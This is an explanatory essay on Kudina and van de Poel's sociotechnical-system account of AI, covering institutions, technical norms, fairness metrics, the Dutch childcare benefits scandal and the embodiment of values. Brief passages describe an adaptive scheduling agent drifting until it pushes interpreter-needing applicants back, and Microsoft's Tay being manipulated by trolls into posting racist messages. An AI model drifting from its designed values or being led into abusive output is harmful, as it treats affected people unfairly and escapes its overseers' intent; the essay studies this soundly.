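# Kudina and van de Poel on AI as a Sociotechnical System

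## The 2024 paper and the parts of a sociotechnical system

A sociotechnical system depends on technology, people and social rules together to work. Civil aviation, a common example, needs pilots, air-traffic controllers, licensing rules and insurance as well as aircraft and runways. Kudina and van de Poel (2024), two philosophers at Delft University of Technology, apply this idea to artificial intelligence (AI) in *A sociotechnical system perspective on AI*. They argue that debates about AI still focus too much on the technology and too little on the larger systems in which people use it. Their example is talk of "fair algorithms" or "explainable AI", which suggests that fairness and explainability depend on the technology alone.

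The paper fills nine pages of the journal *Minds and Machines*, including references, and introduces a special issue of five research papers on subjects ranging from contestable AI to automated driving. It makes a conceptual argument, with no experiment or new data. It offers a vocabulary and reasons for using it, and relies on earlier work for most of the detail. The fair test is whether its distinctions are clear and pick out something that other ways of talking about AI miss.

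Olya Kudina studies how technologies affect what moral values mean to people, the subject of her book *Moral Hermeneutics and Technology* (2023). Ibo van de Poel studies how designers can build values into technology, and he co-wrote the earlier papers that supply the 2024 paper's building blocks. The special issue grew out of his project Value Change, which the European Research Council funded. TU Delft's *2.5 million euro ERC grant for Ibo van de Poel* describes the aim as a philosophical theory of value change that would help systems such as energy grids and self-driving cars adapt when values shift. According to the summary on CORDIS, the European Union's database of research projects, one objective was to extend philosophical accounts of how values get into single artifacts to whole sociotechnical systems. The 2024 paper is therefore more an application to AI of a programme that also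 covered gas pipes and power lines than a new theory of AI.

### Where the term comes from

Several fields have used the term "sociotechnical system" in slightly different senses. Kudina and van de Poel list research on technology in the workplace, systems engineering, science and technology studies (the social study of how science and technology come about) and the philosophy of technology, among others. These fields share little beyond the view that a wide range of social factors matters as well as the technical ones.

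Workplace researchers asked how to organise labour around machines. The Delft philosophers use the term "sociotechnical system" differently, and in *Treating socio-technical systems as engineering systems*, Kroes, Franssen and colleagues (2004) warn against confusing the two uses. Kudina and van de Poel draw chiefly on this paper, which van de Poel co-wrote with three others. It began as a talk at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) and became a journal article in 2006.

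It starts from a puzzle about where a system stops and its surroundings begin. The puzzle comes from systems engineering, the branch of engineering that deals with large combinations of artifacts. A working paper from MIT's Engineering Systems Division counted society among the defining dimensions of every engineering system but also called it the "context dimension". Kroes and colleagues object that society can hardly be both a defining dimension of a system and its context. In a companion article, *Modelling infrastructures as socio-technical systems* (2006), Ottens, Franssen and colleagues make a similar complaint about an official engineering standard, whose notion of a system they find problematic for designing something like an intelligent transport network.

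In science and technology studies, the historian Thomas Hughes described power networks in 1987 as seamless webs of physical artifacts, organisations, scientific components, laws and natural resources. The Delft group adopts much of this account but rejects the tendency, common in that field, to treat social and technical elements as nodes of the same sort. They argue that modelling such a system requires specifying what kinds of element it contains and how they relate, which the idea of a seamless web leaves open. Their building blocks are meant to specify both.

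### Two ideas and three building blocks

The 2024 paper has two main ideas. The first is that technologies are parts of larger systems. For Kudina and van de Poel, a system is a set of connected elements, such as technologies, people and rules, that serve a shared goal. A system can be almost any size, from the world's banking system to the banking system at a single branch. The second idea is that some of these elements are human or social, and that the system cannot operate without them.

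Stated this broadly, the ideas do not tell an analyst what to leave out. Kroes and colleagues propose that an element belongs to the system if the system needs it to perform its intended function and if somebody can design it. In aviation, the tyre of a landing gear works without a person performing any part of its function, while an aircraft needs a pilot. Civil aviation as a whole needs both people and social rules, and Kroes and colleagues think the term "socio-technical system" fits only at this level. They also ask what would remain without the people and rules. There would be a luggage system, a runway, an air-traffic control system and a booking system, and it is hard to name any technical relation that joins these into a single system. This seems a good argument because it treats the social elements as part of what holds the system together, not just as an outside influence.

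Kroes and colleagues admit at the end of their paper that the test works only if the system has a definite function. A tyre has one, but an airport has many stakeholders with different views of what it is for. The 2024 definition has the same problem because it relies on a "shared goal". A minister may value a benefits office for catching fraud while a claimant values it for paying the rent, and the definition gives no way to decide which of these is the office's goal.

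There are three kinds of building block inside the boundary. One is the technical artifact, a designed physical object together with a plan for its proper use. A person can also chisel wood with a screwdriver, and a sturdy screwdriver may survive it, so physical structure alone does not make driving screws its proper function. That also depends on what designers and users intend. Kroes and colleagues call this combination of physical structure and intention the dual nature of technical artifacts.

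Human agents are the people in the system, and they can relate to it in different ways. A pilot performs a task within air transport, and an automatic pilot could in principle take that task over. A passenger is a user, and replacing passengers with what Kroes and colleagues call "auto-passengers" would be absurd. Some of the people who work inside the system also change it as they go, so redesign no longer comes from one central point outside it, as it does in traditional engineering.

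Institutions are formal or informal social rules that guide how people act. The word does not refer to organisations here, so a rule that a tax office must answer letters within six weeks would be an institution, but the office itself would not. Institutions mostly grow out of past dealings between people, though Kudina and van de Poel add that people can design them to some extent. A new system may need new institutions, and they give user manuals, operating instructions and insurance policies as examples.

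### Taking an institution apart

For a closer look at institutions van de Poel turned, in an article of 2020, to a scheme from political science. In 1995 Crawford and Ostrom, in *A Grammar of Institutions*, had proposed a syntax for the statements that guide behaviour. A statement can have up to five parts, whose initials give the scheme its name, ADICO:

- Attributes: the people to whom the statement applies.
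- Deontic operator: the word that permits, obliges or forbids, such as "may", "must" or "must not".
- Aim: the action or result in question.
- Conditions: when, where and how the statement applies.
- Or else: the sanction for not complying.

Every statement has attributes, an aim and conditions. A statement with only these is a shared strategy, something people do because it suits them. Adding a deontic operator makes it a norm, and adding an "or else" as well makes it a rule. Watkins and Westphal (2015) repeat Ostrom's examples in *People Don’t Talk in Institutional Statements*. When a phone call drops, the person who placed it calls back, which is a shared strategy. People who use the microwave must clean up their own mess, which is a norm. Villagers must not let their animals trample the irrigation channels, or else the owner pays a fine, which is a rule.

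In an invented example from welfare administration, caseworkers (attributes) must (deontic operator) hear the applicant (aim) before they stop a benefit (conditions), or else a court annuls the decision (or else). This is a rule because it has all five parts. Without the annulment, it is a norm. Colleagues still expect the hearing, and a caseworker who skips it may meet some disapproval, but the decision stands. If "must" is removed too, only a habit remains. Caseworkers call applicants before stopping a benefit, perhaps because it saves them angry letters later. The office might look the same in all three cases on an ordinary day, but the difference shows when a caseworker is in a hurry and could skip the hearing.

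On Ostrom's account, as Watkins and Westphal explain it, a sanction counts as an "or else" only if it results from collective action, another rule or norm backs it, and there is some provision for monitoring violations. The hearing rule therefore needs a right of appeal, a court with a duty to annul, and a file that shows whether anyone spoke to the applicant. Siddiki, Brady and Frantz (2023), in *The Institutional Grammar*, describe a revised version of the scheme in which an "or else" can be a complete statement with its own actor and its own "must".

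The revised grammar also separates statements that direct behaviour from statements that define things, and the example doesn't fit clearly into either group. Annulment removes the decision without directly penalising anyone, whereas a fine would penalise the caseworker. The whole sentence could therefore be read as a definition of a valid decision. On that reading, the rule protects applicants more by undoing mistakes than by deterring them, and undoing mistakes doesn't help an applicant who never appeals.

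The line between norms and rules is also less firm than the grammar makes it look. *The Grammar of Institutions* (2008), a critique with nearly the same title as the original, argues that outside routine one can always assume some "or else", and that people who obey a rule often don't know the penalty and act on feeling.

There is some field evidence for looking beyond written regulations when listing the institutions of a system. Watkins and Westphal used the grammar to study how ten groups around Chicago decide on the restoration of oak woodland, drawing on 80 interviews and more than 50 observed meetings and workdays. They found that norms, and not just rules, were common and guided what people did. They had to extract the statements by hand because the people they interviewed told stories about how things get done instead of reciting rules. The finding may apply less to benefits offices,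 since many of the conservation groups had volunteers, who may rely on norms more than civil servants do.

### What AI adds

Kroes and colleagues treated automation as replacing a human agent with hardware, as when a machine takes over a pilot's task. Van de Poel went further in 2020, arguing that AI differs from traditional hardware because it is autonomous, interactive and adaptive. It acts without a person steering each step, exchanges inputs and outputs with its surroundings, and can change its own behaviour as a result. Kudina and van de Poel grant that older sociotechnical systems also learn and adapt, but through their people. An airline's procedures change after an accident, for example, because investigators and managers change them. In an AI system, some of the technical parts can adapt themselves.

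That is close to the role that Kroes and colleagues had given to people who redesign a system from within, except that now there may be no redesigner with a purpose. Van de Poel therefore added two building blocks, artificial agents and technical norms. An artificial agent is a designed, non-human part of a system that acts autonomously, interacts and adapts, but in his view has no intentions. A technical norm is an encoded or learned rule that regulates artificial agents as institutions regulate people. The 2024 paper's term for these norms is "technical rules". Designers can write them into the agents beforehand, or the agents can learn them from their environment and from interacting with each other and with people.

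The term "institutions" doesn't fit these norms because they take effect differently. An institution works through shared expectations. The caseworker, for example, knows that others expect a hearing and that a court may step in. On van de Poel's account, an artificial agent has no such expectations, so somebody has to translate the rule into a form that acts on the agent.

Suppose a software agent now issues the decisions. A technical norm could prevent it from stopping a benefit unless the file contains a record of a hearing. The caseworker can break the rule and take the consequences, but the agent cannot, unless its designers allow exceptions, as they might for urgent cases. The agent checks only for a record, so somebody still has to listen to the applicant, and whether they do it properly depends on the old institution.

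The following table sorts the building blocks by what an analyst has to refer to in order to explain how they work.

| | Intentions | Physical causes |
|---|---|---|
| Objects | Technical artifacts | Technical artifacts |
| Agents | Human agents | Artificial agents |
| Rules | Institutions | Technical norms |

Technical artifacts appear twice because they have a dual nature. A screwdriver, for example, depends on both its steel and its purpose. For agents and rules, the right-hand column lists what van de Poel added for AI.

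The table depends on the claim that artificial agents lack intentions, and van de Poel acknowledged that philosophers disagree about this. John Searle defended the claim at length, while Daniel Dennett took an opposite view. The framework could probably rely on a weaker claim, that people and artificial agents differ enough that an analyst should list them separately. The differences in how they learn and in who answers for them may justify doing so.

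Language models, which take instructions in ordinary prose, make the two kinds of rule even harder to tell apart. In 2020 van de Poel wrote that artificial agents cannot directly perceive or follow institutions. An agency can now give a caseworker and a model the same written sentence about hearings, and both may act on it. He could still count the sentence as an institution for the caseworker and a technical norm for the model, since it works in the model only through causes. That position is consistent, but it means that nobody can tell an institution from a technical norm by reading the rulebook. One has to look at what the caseworker and the model each do with the sentence, including when following it is inconvenient.

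## Why the authors want AI ethics and governance to address the whole system

Kudina and van de Poel argue from the example of a government agency that uses an algorithm to find possible welfare fraud. They grant that fairness depends partly on the algorithm. The agency can check its model against fairness metrics, which are numerical tests of whether a model treats groups of people alike. But researchers have proposed several of these metrics, and they conflict.

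Kudina and van de Poel don't work through a conflict between fairness tests, but simple arithmetic produces one. Suppose an algorithm checks two groups of 1,000 claimants for fraud, and 100 people in the first group and 20 in the second have committed it. In both groups, it catches 80% of the fraudsters and wrongly flags 10% of the honest claimants. In the first group it flags 80 fraudsters and 90 honest people, so 47% of its flags are right. In the second it flags 16 fraudsters and 98 honest people, so only 14% are right. The algorithm therefore passes a test of equal error rates but fails a test of equally reliable flags. Adjusting it can't satisfy both tests as long as fraud is more common in one group and the algorithm flags some honest people.

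The agency therefore needs to know the setting to choose between the tests. Kudina and van de Poel would have it ask which kinds of unfairness are likely there, and which people depend most on its decisions and need protection from unfair ones. If a flag only leads to a second look at the file, the agency might tolerate many false flags. If a flag stops the income of a family without savings, the agency should give false accusations much more weight.

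Even a well-chosen metric doesn't make the outcome fair, because the outcome also depends on the political climate around fraud and on what happens after the algorithm flags someone. Kudina and van de Poel ask whether officials may deviate from the algorithm's advice, whether the agency prioritizes finding fraud or avoiding unjust accusations, whether citizens can object and supply evidence, and whether they can appeal to someone independent.

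These questions suggest a comparison that the authors don't make. Two offices run the same model on similar claimants. In one, officials can set a flag aside, and claimants see the evidence and can answer it. In the other, managers reward officials for the number of fraud cases they close, and a flag stops the payment. The model scores the same on every metric in both offices, yet few people would call the offices equally fair. This is a strong argument that fairness isn't a property of the model alone, but it doesn't show how much of the unfairness in a typical agency comes from the model.

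Gilman (2026), in *Code and Consequences*, reports that agencies around the world have used fraud-detection algorithms to wrongly accuse thousands of people, some of whom went bankrupt or lost their jobs. In the special issue, Buijsman and Veluwenkamp analyse one such case, the Dutch childcare benefits scandal. In 2013 the Dutch tax agency began using an algorithm that gave benefit applications a risk score and labelled some as potentially fraudulent. It wrongly labelled many people with dual nationality.

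An official made the final decision, but management deliberately told officials as little as possible. They saw only whether an application was suspicious, with no reasons, and applicants couldn't add information at this first stage. Officials could check the whole file once they had decided to investigate, but this took a long time. They often viewed the labelled applicants very critically, and small errors in an application could lead to penalties. In July 2020 the Dutch data protection authority found the use of dual nationality unlawful and discriminatory. The affair played an important part in the cabinet's resignation in 2021.

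The case closely matches the authors' list of questions, but it can't separate the two sources of unfairness, because the model was also at fault. It shows that an office's rules can let a bad model do great harm, though it is harder to say whether a good model would have done much harm in the same office. Buijsman and Veluwenkamp report that the agency kept requesting and using the nationality data even after the authority's finding. This detail favours the wider view, because a better metric would not have fixed the problem.

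### Institutions, culture and governance

Kudina and van de Poel name three elements that other approaches to AI leave out or treat as less important. The first is institutions, meaning social rules. Even fields that stress the human side, such as human-computer interaction, do not always look at these rules. Someone who studies only the official and the screen may learn whether the official understands a flag, but would have to study the agency's rules to learn whether the official may overrule it and what happens to officials who do.

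Culture includes people's shared beliefs and expectations. These get into training data, and using an AI system can reinforce or challenge them. They also affect how people adopt a system and whether they think it works. In *A Sociotechnical Approach to AI Policy*, Chen and Metcalf (2024) describe SepsisWatch, a machine learning program that helps clinicians at Duke University Hospital spot sepsis. Its designers had modelled the diagnostic authority of physicians, but nurses and technicians ended up doing most of the work of interpreting its outputs. The program upset hierarchies and broke unspoken rules, and it worked partly because staff repaired the disruption, none of which a test of diagnostic accuracy would have shown.

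Kudina and van de Poel admit that culture may be just an informal institution. They list it separately because analysts of AI often neglect it, so the listing works better as a reminder than as a separate category.

Kudina and van de Poel argue that AI governance needs more than ethical guidelines and good design. Somebody also has to coordinate technical, social and economic choices, which they say takes politics. An assessor therefore has to ask who has the power to change the things that cause trouble. Chen and Metcalf's account of an American app for home health aides shows why. In 2016 federal lawmakers required Medicaid-funded aides to use an app that tracks their location and logs their activities. The law said the app should be minimally burdensome, but the federal government gave little guidance, and states and vendors made intrusive choices. Much of the aides' work didn't divide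 into tasks they could log, and they felt surveilled. A developer could have improved the app, but only legislators could decide whether this kind of monitoring suited care work.

### Disruption and design

Kudina and van de Poel also argue that AI may disrupt existing systems more deeply than other new technologies because it may add new fundamental building blocks, namely artificial agents and technical norms. In an energy system, for example, AI could allow real-time trading and improve delivery but also create new vulnerabilities. They add that social media have already disrupted democracy, that social robots have challenged the line between human and non-human, and that ChatGPT is disrupting writing and education.

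The fact that AI adds new building blocks to a system is a weak reason to think it disrupts the system more deeply. Chen and Metcalf retell the study that gave rise to the term "socio-technical". After the Second World War, researchers from Britain's Tavistock Institute visited a coal mine where the miners had worked in small, stable teams paid by weight. The owner then brought in large machines that needed many workers at once. This broke up the teams, and discontent and slowdowns wiped out the gains in efficiency. The machines disrupted the mine deeply, though none of them was an artificial agent. Conversely, a spam filter can adapt itself every day without changing much about the office that uses it.

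A narrower claim holds up better, though it is a reconstruction and not Kudina and van de Poel's own wording. Many institutions control a system by controlling people through training, licences and instructions. These institutions don't directly control a technical part that can change its own behaviour, so somebody has to add new institutions or write technical norms. This fits their view that AI may require new operator skills, institutions and laws, and perhaps new moral and legal concepts.

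Their advice to designers follows from the same view. General principles and fairness metrics aren't enough, so designers should work out what fairness or explainability requires in the particular system that will use the AI. They should also design institutions along with the technology. For systems too complex to design as a whole, Kudina and van de Poel suggest designing interventions instead. Nobody can design the political climate around welfare fraud, but an agency can require officials to write down a reason before acting on a flag, or give claimants six weeks to respond. The advice is sensible but thin, because the paper doesn't explain how to choose between interventions or tell whether one has worked.

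### The special issue and a military application

The five research papers add to the method. The paper on contestable AI combines features such as human review with development practices that treat dissent as a resource, so that people can challenge a system and designers can learn from their challenges. The paper on automated driving uses two tests to look for gaps in responsibility. "Tracking" checks whether the system responds to the intentions of the people who operate it, and "tracing" checks whether responsibility leads back to people with a suitable part in the decisions. A paper on energy systems examines whether AI helps or hinders three functions of democracy: including people, forming a common will and making decisions.

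Buijsman and Veluwenkamp propose warnings, which they call "defeaters", for officials who can't check an algorithm's output themselves. A warning could give officials a reason to doubt the algorithm, such as a notice that an application looks unlike the training data, or a reason to think the output is wrong, such as evidence that the applicant has lived at the stated address and paid taxes for years. To find useful warnings, designers would go through five sources of error: general inaccuracy, changes in the world since training, missing information, bias and spurious correlations. In the Dutch case, changing only the nationality and checking whether the label changed would probably have exposed the bias. Buijsman and Veluwenkamp concede that warnings take time and that officials weighing conflicting evidence may sometimes make worse decisions.

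In *Toward Sociotechnical AI*, Dobbe and Wolters (2024) study how financial firms build, release and monitor machine-learning models. They find that these practices focus on technical measures and neglect the setting. They sort the resulting vulnerabilities along eight dimensions, which they checked in interviews. They also point out that van de Poel's 2020 account of AI systems offers no empirical grounding. Their study supplies some, but all the firms relied on one outside company for these practices. They have also not tested the guidelines they propose.

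Outside the special issue, the framework has reached the debate on military law. The Lieber Institute's *Military AI as Sociotechnical Systems* (2025), by the law professor Mitt Regan, quotes Kudina and van de Poel's definition of a system and applies it to targeting. United Nations talks on AI weapons have focused on weapons that find and strike targets without human intervention. Regan thinks this is too narrow, because armies also use AI to list potential targets for people to approve, as Israel has done in Gaza. Critics say that an order to strike many targets quickly leaves those people less able to weigh other information. If they are right, the danger comes from the orders and the pace of strikes as well as from the software.

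Regan's historical example is the USS Vincennes, an American warship that shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988 and killed 290 people. The ship's equipment correctly showed that the plane was climbing, but key crew members reported that it was descending. Investigators blamed human error. Later research found that the display gave the plane's altitude but not its rate of change, so operators had to work out the rate during a firefight. A systems engineer had suggested displaying it, but the designers left it out. The example supports Regan's point that a mistake in use can start years earlier in design.

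His article is commentary and is not binding. According to Chen and Metcalf, official practice is mixed. The American standards agency NIST describes AI systems as inherently socio-technical. But a proposal that AI standards should also consider sociotechnical aspects failed during negotiations on the European Union's AI Act, and the final text focuses on technical standards.

### Conflicting goals, open boundaries and ascribed agency

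The definition that Regan borrows includes a "shared goal", which is hard to find in a benefits office and even harder to find in targeting. A person on a target list doesn't share the targeting system's goal, just as a wrongly accused parent didn't share the tax agency's. Kudina and van de Poel don't answer this objection, but their text suggests a reply. They count rules and technologies, which have no goals of their own, among the elements of a system. A "shared goal" therefore can't be a goal that every element has, and is better read as a function that the elements serve together. Kudina and van de Poel also ask whether a welfare agency puts finding fraud or avoiding unjust accusations first, so they seem to treat the goal as something to investigate. On this reading, an analyst can state a system's function and record who disputes it.

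This reply saves the definition, but it gives a lot of power to whoever states the function. A wrongful accusation is a side effect if the system's function is to find fraud, but a breakdown if its function is to pay people what the law grants them. Chen and Metcalf recommend asking what power inequalities are at play, and that question is as useful for examining the analyst's own description as for examining the agency.

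Another objection is that Kudina and van de Poel give no rule for choosing how large a system to study, so an analysis can leave out people the system affects. Chen and Metcalf report that OpenAI, to make a chatbot less toxic, used an outsourcing firm in Kenya whose poorly paid workers labelled descriptions of sexual abuse and violence. An analyst who studies only the chatbot and its users will see only an improvement. Leaving the system's boundary open can also blur responsibility, because a developer can always say that the harm arose elsewhere in the system. According to Chen and Metcalf, some technologists have arguably used the word "sociotechnical" this way, to put difficult social questions outside engineers' duties.

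Kudina and van de Poel reply briefly that people remain the moral agents who make decisions about AI systems. This rules out blaming the algorithm, but it doesn't establish which people are responsible. Chen and Metcalf go further and argue that the sociotechnical perspective widens responsibility by making developers, deployers and regulators all accountable for how a system works among people.

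A fuller reply, also not taken from the paper, would use the building blocks as a checklist and ask who could have changed each one. In the Dutch case, somebody let the model use nationality, managers withheld the reasons from officials, and somebody set up a first stage in which applicants had no say. Blaming the managers doesn't make the designers any less responsible. Regan argues similarly that accountability can lie with many people at many stages. This reply convincingly answers the charge that the framework excuses people. It helps less with compensation, because victims need a rule about who pays and the framework doesn't supply one.

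The last objection is about treating the artificial agent as a building block. In *Agents without Agency*, Timaite and Castelle argue that agency is a status people ascribe to something in a social setting, not a property of a model, and that it depends on who has to answer for what happens. They compare six definitions of an agent from 1990s AI research and find that five leave out accountability. They also warn that companies gain from calling their models agents, because the public may then blame the models instead of the developers. If they are right, van de Poel can't use agency to identify a building block, because two observers could disagree about whether the same software has agency without either misdescribing it.

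Kudina and van de Poel give part of the reply themselves. They describe artificial agents as non-intentional and reserve moral agency for people, so they don't invite the shift of blame that worries Timaite and Castelle. The rest of the reply, which they don't give, is that the category could drop the word "agent" and depend on whether a component changes its own behaviour in response to its surroundings without anyone editing it. Observers can check this, and people who disagree about agency could still agree about it.

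The repair makes the category clearer but also smaller. Buijsman and Veluwenkamp report that Bulgarian criminals who had defrauded the Dutch benefits system changed their methods after their fraud was discovered. Many people who worked with the tax agency's algorithm knew this, but nobody updated the model. In that respect, at least, the algorithm did not adapt itself. By the stricter test, it may have been an ordinary technical artifact. If so, the scandal closest to Kudina and van de Poel's own example didn't depend on the building blocks that are supposed to make AI special.

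## Whether values can be built into an AI system

Advice to design an AI system for fairness assumes that designers can build values into a system. Some philosophers deny this and hold that technology is neutral. Van de Poel argued in 2020 that designers can do it, and tried to specify when they have succeeded. An expert group of the European Union had told developers to respect human autonomy, prevent harm, and make AI fair and explicable. Van de Poel wanted a test for whether a system respects such values, because without one nobody can check.

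### Intended, embodied and realised value

The intended value of a system is the value its designers aim for. The embodied value is the one the design delivers when people use the system properly, provided it does so because someone designed it to. The realised value is the one that results from actual use.

Van de Poel thought a judgement about a design should rest on its embodied value. Designers can aim for safety and fail to achieve it. Results are known only once the system is running, and they may have little to do with the design. For example, a single fatal crash in freak conditions doesn't show that a self-driving car is unsafe.

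This reasoning depends on van de Poel's general view that something is valuable if there are good reasons to value it, whether or not anybody does. Those reasons must come from the thing itself. Someone who has promised a vase to a friend has a reason to guard it against thieves, but that reason comes from the promise, so it doesn't make the vase valuable.

A technical artifact therefore embodies a value V if it meets two connected conditions:

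1. Somebody designed the artifact for V.
2. Using it is conducive to V in appropriate circumstances, because somebody designed it for V.

Van de Poel tried the definition on four cases.

| Artifact | Value or disvalue | Designed for it? | Conducive to it? | Embodies it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sea dike | Safety from flooding | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Bread knife | Killing | No | It can be | No |
| Badly designed pacemaker | Well-being | Yes | No | No |
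| Recommender system | Untruth | No | Yes | No |

The recommender system is the hard case for van de Poel's view. Its designers wanted to serve customers, but it systematically contributes to filter bubbles and so to untruth. Since nobody intended this, van de Poel has to deny that the system embodies untruth, and he admits that this conclusion might seem mistaken.

He kept the intention condition anyway, arguing that without it every possible misuse would give an artifact another value, and the bread knife would embody killing. He proposed that designers have a duty to redesign once a harm occurs systematically. Until they redesign the recommender, it fails to embody certain positive values.

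The bread knife is a weaker argument than it looks. Killing isn't part of the knife's proper use, so a definition that counted only the systematic effects of proper use would exclude it. The same definition would include filter bubbles, which come from using a recommender as its designers meant. One drawback is that a dike that gives walkers a good view would embody recreation as well as safety. But the definition would probably suit AI better. Koenig and Rone (2026) point out in *From tech wars to tech culture wars?* that values often get into AI unintentionally, at different stages of its life cycle.

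Even so, distinguishing the three values helps show what needs repair. If officials ignore a well-made warning, the office should change how they use the system, perhaps by giving them more time for each file. If the warning never appears, somebody has to change the design. If the system discriminates in a way nobody had considered, the designers have to add fair treatment to the values they aim for.

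### From components to whole systems

Van de Poel applied the same test to social rules and technical norms. The rule that a caseworker must hear an applicant before stopping a benefit embodies fair treatment if somebody made it to promote fair treatment and following it does so. If caseworkers ignore the rule, it still embodies that value, but the office doesn't put the value into practice. A technical norm embodies a value only if human designers made it for that value, so a norm that artificial agents pick up by themselves embodies none, however useful it is. People have values and can put them into things, but he thought it a category mistake to say that a person embodies a value.

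The design condition is harder to apply to whole systems because most grow out of older ones, and hardly anybody designs one in its entirety. Van de Poel therefore relaxed the condition so that a system embodies a value if the components designed for that value make the system conducive to it. A system is conducive to a value if it realises that value when people and artificial agents follow the relevant institutions and technical norms.

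A system can embody a value even if some of its components don't and the people in it don't personally hold it. If one of the two benefits offices that run the same fraud model treats claimants fairly because of its rules on hearings and appeals, that office embodies fairness, even if the model's developers cared only about accuracy. The definition thus makes precise the claim that fairness doesn't depend on the algorithm alone. It also distinguishes fair treatment that results from a system's design from fair treatment that results from luck. If an office treats people fairly only because one official breaks the rules to correct the model's mistakes, the office may not embody fairness, and the fair treatment may end when she retires.

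### Disembodiment

Artificial agents complicate matters because they can change after their designers have finished. In van de Poel's term, an agent disembodies a value if it once embodied the value but has adapted itself so that it is no longer conducive to that value under normal circumstances. Suppose designers build an agent to schedule hearings fairly, and it keeps learning from how quickly cases close. Applicants who need an interpreter take longer, so the agent gradually moves them to the back of the queue and no longer schedules fairly, even though nobody has edited it.

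Adaptation can also help, since an agent may find ways to serve a value in circumstances its designers never expected. Some researchers hope to get this benefit safely by giving agents explicit representations of values to reason about. Van de Poel granted that it might be easier to stop such an agent from abandoning its values. But philosophers don't agree on which ethical theory to program, and an agent that learns values from its surroundings may learn bad ones.

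Van de Poel drew two lessons. The first is that people must keep monitoring and redesigning an AI system, because it acquires many of its features while it runs. He saw something of a paradox in this, because autonomous systems seem to need less human intervention, yet keeping the right values in them takes continuous human oversight. The second is that designers should consider building values into technical norms as well as agents. Norms regulate what agents do, and designers can make some norms unchangeable. In the scheduling example, a fixed norm could cap every applicant's wait at six weeks, whatever the agent learns.

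In *AI, Control and Unintended Consequences*, van de Poel (2023) proposed that designers build in "meta-values" such as reversibility, transparency and accountability as hard constraints on how a system evolves. For example, a system could store earlier versions of itself so that its operators can return to one. He left out fairness and the avoidance of harm because what counts as fair or harmful depends more on context and is more open to change. The same may be true of accountability, so reversibility is the most convincing of his candidates. Even reversibility has limits, as he acknowledged, because restoring an old version doesn't reverse everything the system has done. It wouldn't undo the delays for applicants who had already waited too long, for instance.

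### Values that change

On this view, fairness is open to change because values are tools for dealing with moral problems. In *Understanding technology-induced value change* (2022), van de Poel and Kudina developed this account from the work of the American pragmatist philosopher John Dewey. They explain that people bring general values from earlier experience to a new situation, but also react to it directly. If the two clash, people start to inquire and may change a value or form a new one. Kudina and van de Poel adopt this account in their 2024 paper, where they say that values guide people in problematic situations and are also products of human dealings with technology.

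One of their cases is Google Glass, the camera-equipped goggles that Google introduced in 2013. Google understood privacy as the wearer's control over personal data. People nearby felt uneasy even when the device wasn't recording, and began to think of privacy in terms of shared spaces as well. Van de Poel and Kudina call such a local reinterpretation "value dynamism". If the change carries over to other situations, they call it "value adaptation". For example, court cases against Google in about 2014 helped establish a right to be forgotten online. "Value emergence" is the appearance of a new value, such as sustainability. Van de Poel also describes explainability as a somewhat new value, one that people articulated because machine learning was so opaque.

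This account may not fit a definition that refers to what designers intended. In *Values in responsible research and innovation*, Boenink and Kudina (2020) give a reason for doubt when they warn of an "entity trap", the habit of treating values as ready-made things that only need to be identified. Respect for autonomy may be on every hospital's list of values, but a doctor can't learn from the list how to respect the autonomy of a patient who has come in with a minor complaint three weeks in a row. An instruction to "design for V" could easily lead designers into this trap.

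The two accounts are compatible if a claim that a system embodies a value also specifies how people understand that value and when. Glass may have embodied privacy as Google understood it, but not the privacy that other diners in a restaurant wanted. This qualification, which van de Poel doesn't spell out, has the odd implication that a system can stop embodying fairness even though neither the system nor its use has changed, because people have found good reasons to understand fairness differently. This differs from disembodiment, which requires an agent to adapt itself, and monitoring the software alone wouldn't reveal it.

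Designers can prepare for such changes to some extent. In *Value Change and Technological Design*, Van Der Weij, Steinert and colleagues (2023), a group that includes van de Poel, recommend technologies that people can adjust or use in several ways. They also recommend "value robustness", which means preferring a design that is good enough under several understandings of a value to one that is best under today's. For example, a benefits agency might choose a model that does tolerably on two conflicting fairness tests over one that does best on the currently favoured test, in case the law or public opinion later favours the other.

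Value alignment, the attempt to make AI behave in accordance with human values, faces the same problem. Tzeng and Dignum (2025) argue in *Rethinking How AI Embeds and Adapts to Human Values* that AI systems should reason about values over the long term and adapt as those values evolve. In their example, a virtual assistant's user values honesty, but the user's manager tells them to withhold information from a client during negotiations. One compromise doesn't show that the user no longer values honesty, so an assistant that inferred values from single acts would probably get them wrong.

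Disembodiment shows the risk in Kudina and van de Poel's proposal. An agent stops serving the old value whether it has correctly followed a change in people's values or merely drifted. Someone has to judge which has happened, because the agent's adaptation alone can't show it.

The AI may also have caused the change. *Value Malleability and its implication for AI alignment*, a 2023 workshop paper, argues that AI should neither cause illegitimate value change nor prevent legitimate change. The pragmatist account suggests asking whether the people affected worked out the new value in response to a problem or just got used to what the technology did, though van de Poel and Kudina don't state this test. The diners' new ideas about privacy would pass, but a public that had simply stopped noticing the cameras would be a more doubtful case.

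### Johnson and Verdicchio's case against embedding

In *The sociotechnical entanglement of AI and values*, Deborah Johnson and Mario Verdicchio (2024) say they think that talk of embedding values is a mistake. They define a value as something that a person or group regards as important. They distinguish two meanings of "AI", one of which is computational artifacts, such as algorithms, programs and robots. They argue that these artifacts can't contain values because values are abstract social notions and code is a string of zeros and ones. A program may store "male" as 0 and "female" as 1, but the digits stand for gender only because people agree that they do.

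"AI" can also refer to sociotechnical systems, the meaning Kudina and van de Poel prefer. In that sense, AI and values are at least both social. But "embedding" still seems to them the wrong word, because it suggests that somebody inserts fixed values into a system. In their view, people attribute values to a system because of its effects on things they care about. Kudina and van de Poel combine this view with co-production, the thesis that technology and society, including society's values, shape each other.

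Their example of job advertising comes from an experiment by Lambrecht and Tucker, who ran an advertisement for jobs in science and engineering on a social network. The advertisement was deliberately gender-neutral, but fewer women than men saw it. The network auctioned the space on each user's page, and space on young women's pages cost more because advertisers of consumer products competed for it. An algorithm that kept advertising costs down therefore showed the advertisement to fewer women. According to Johnson and Verdicchio, the gender bias came from the code in combination with the auction, the advertisers' priorities and social ideas about gender, rather than from the code itself.

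Tay was a chatbot that Microsoft released on Twitter to learn how people there talked. Internet trolls organised a campaign to corrupt it, and Microsoft shut it down in less than a day because it was posting racist, sexist and antisemitic messages. Johnson and Verdicchio accept that Tay was racist, but only if "Tay" includes the people it learned from. To prevent such messages, programmers would have needed up-to-date knowledge of society's attitudes and control over whom Tay talked to, as well as better code. The case also illustrates co-production, since racism in society shaped Tay, and Tay extended the meaning of "racism" to a new, technological instance.

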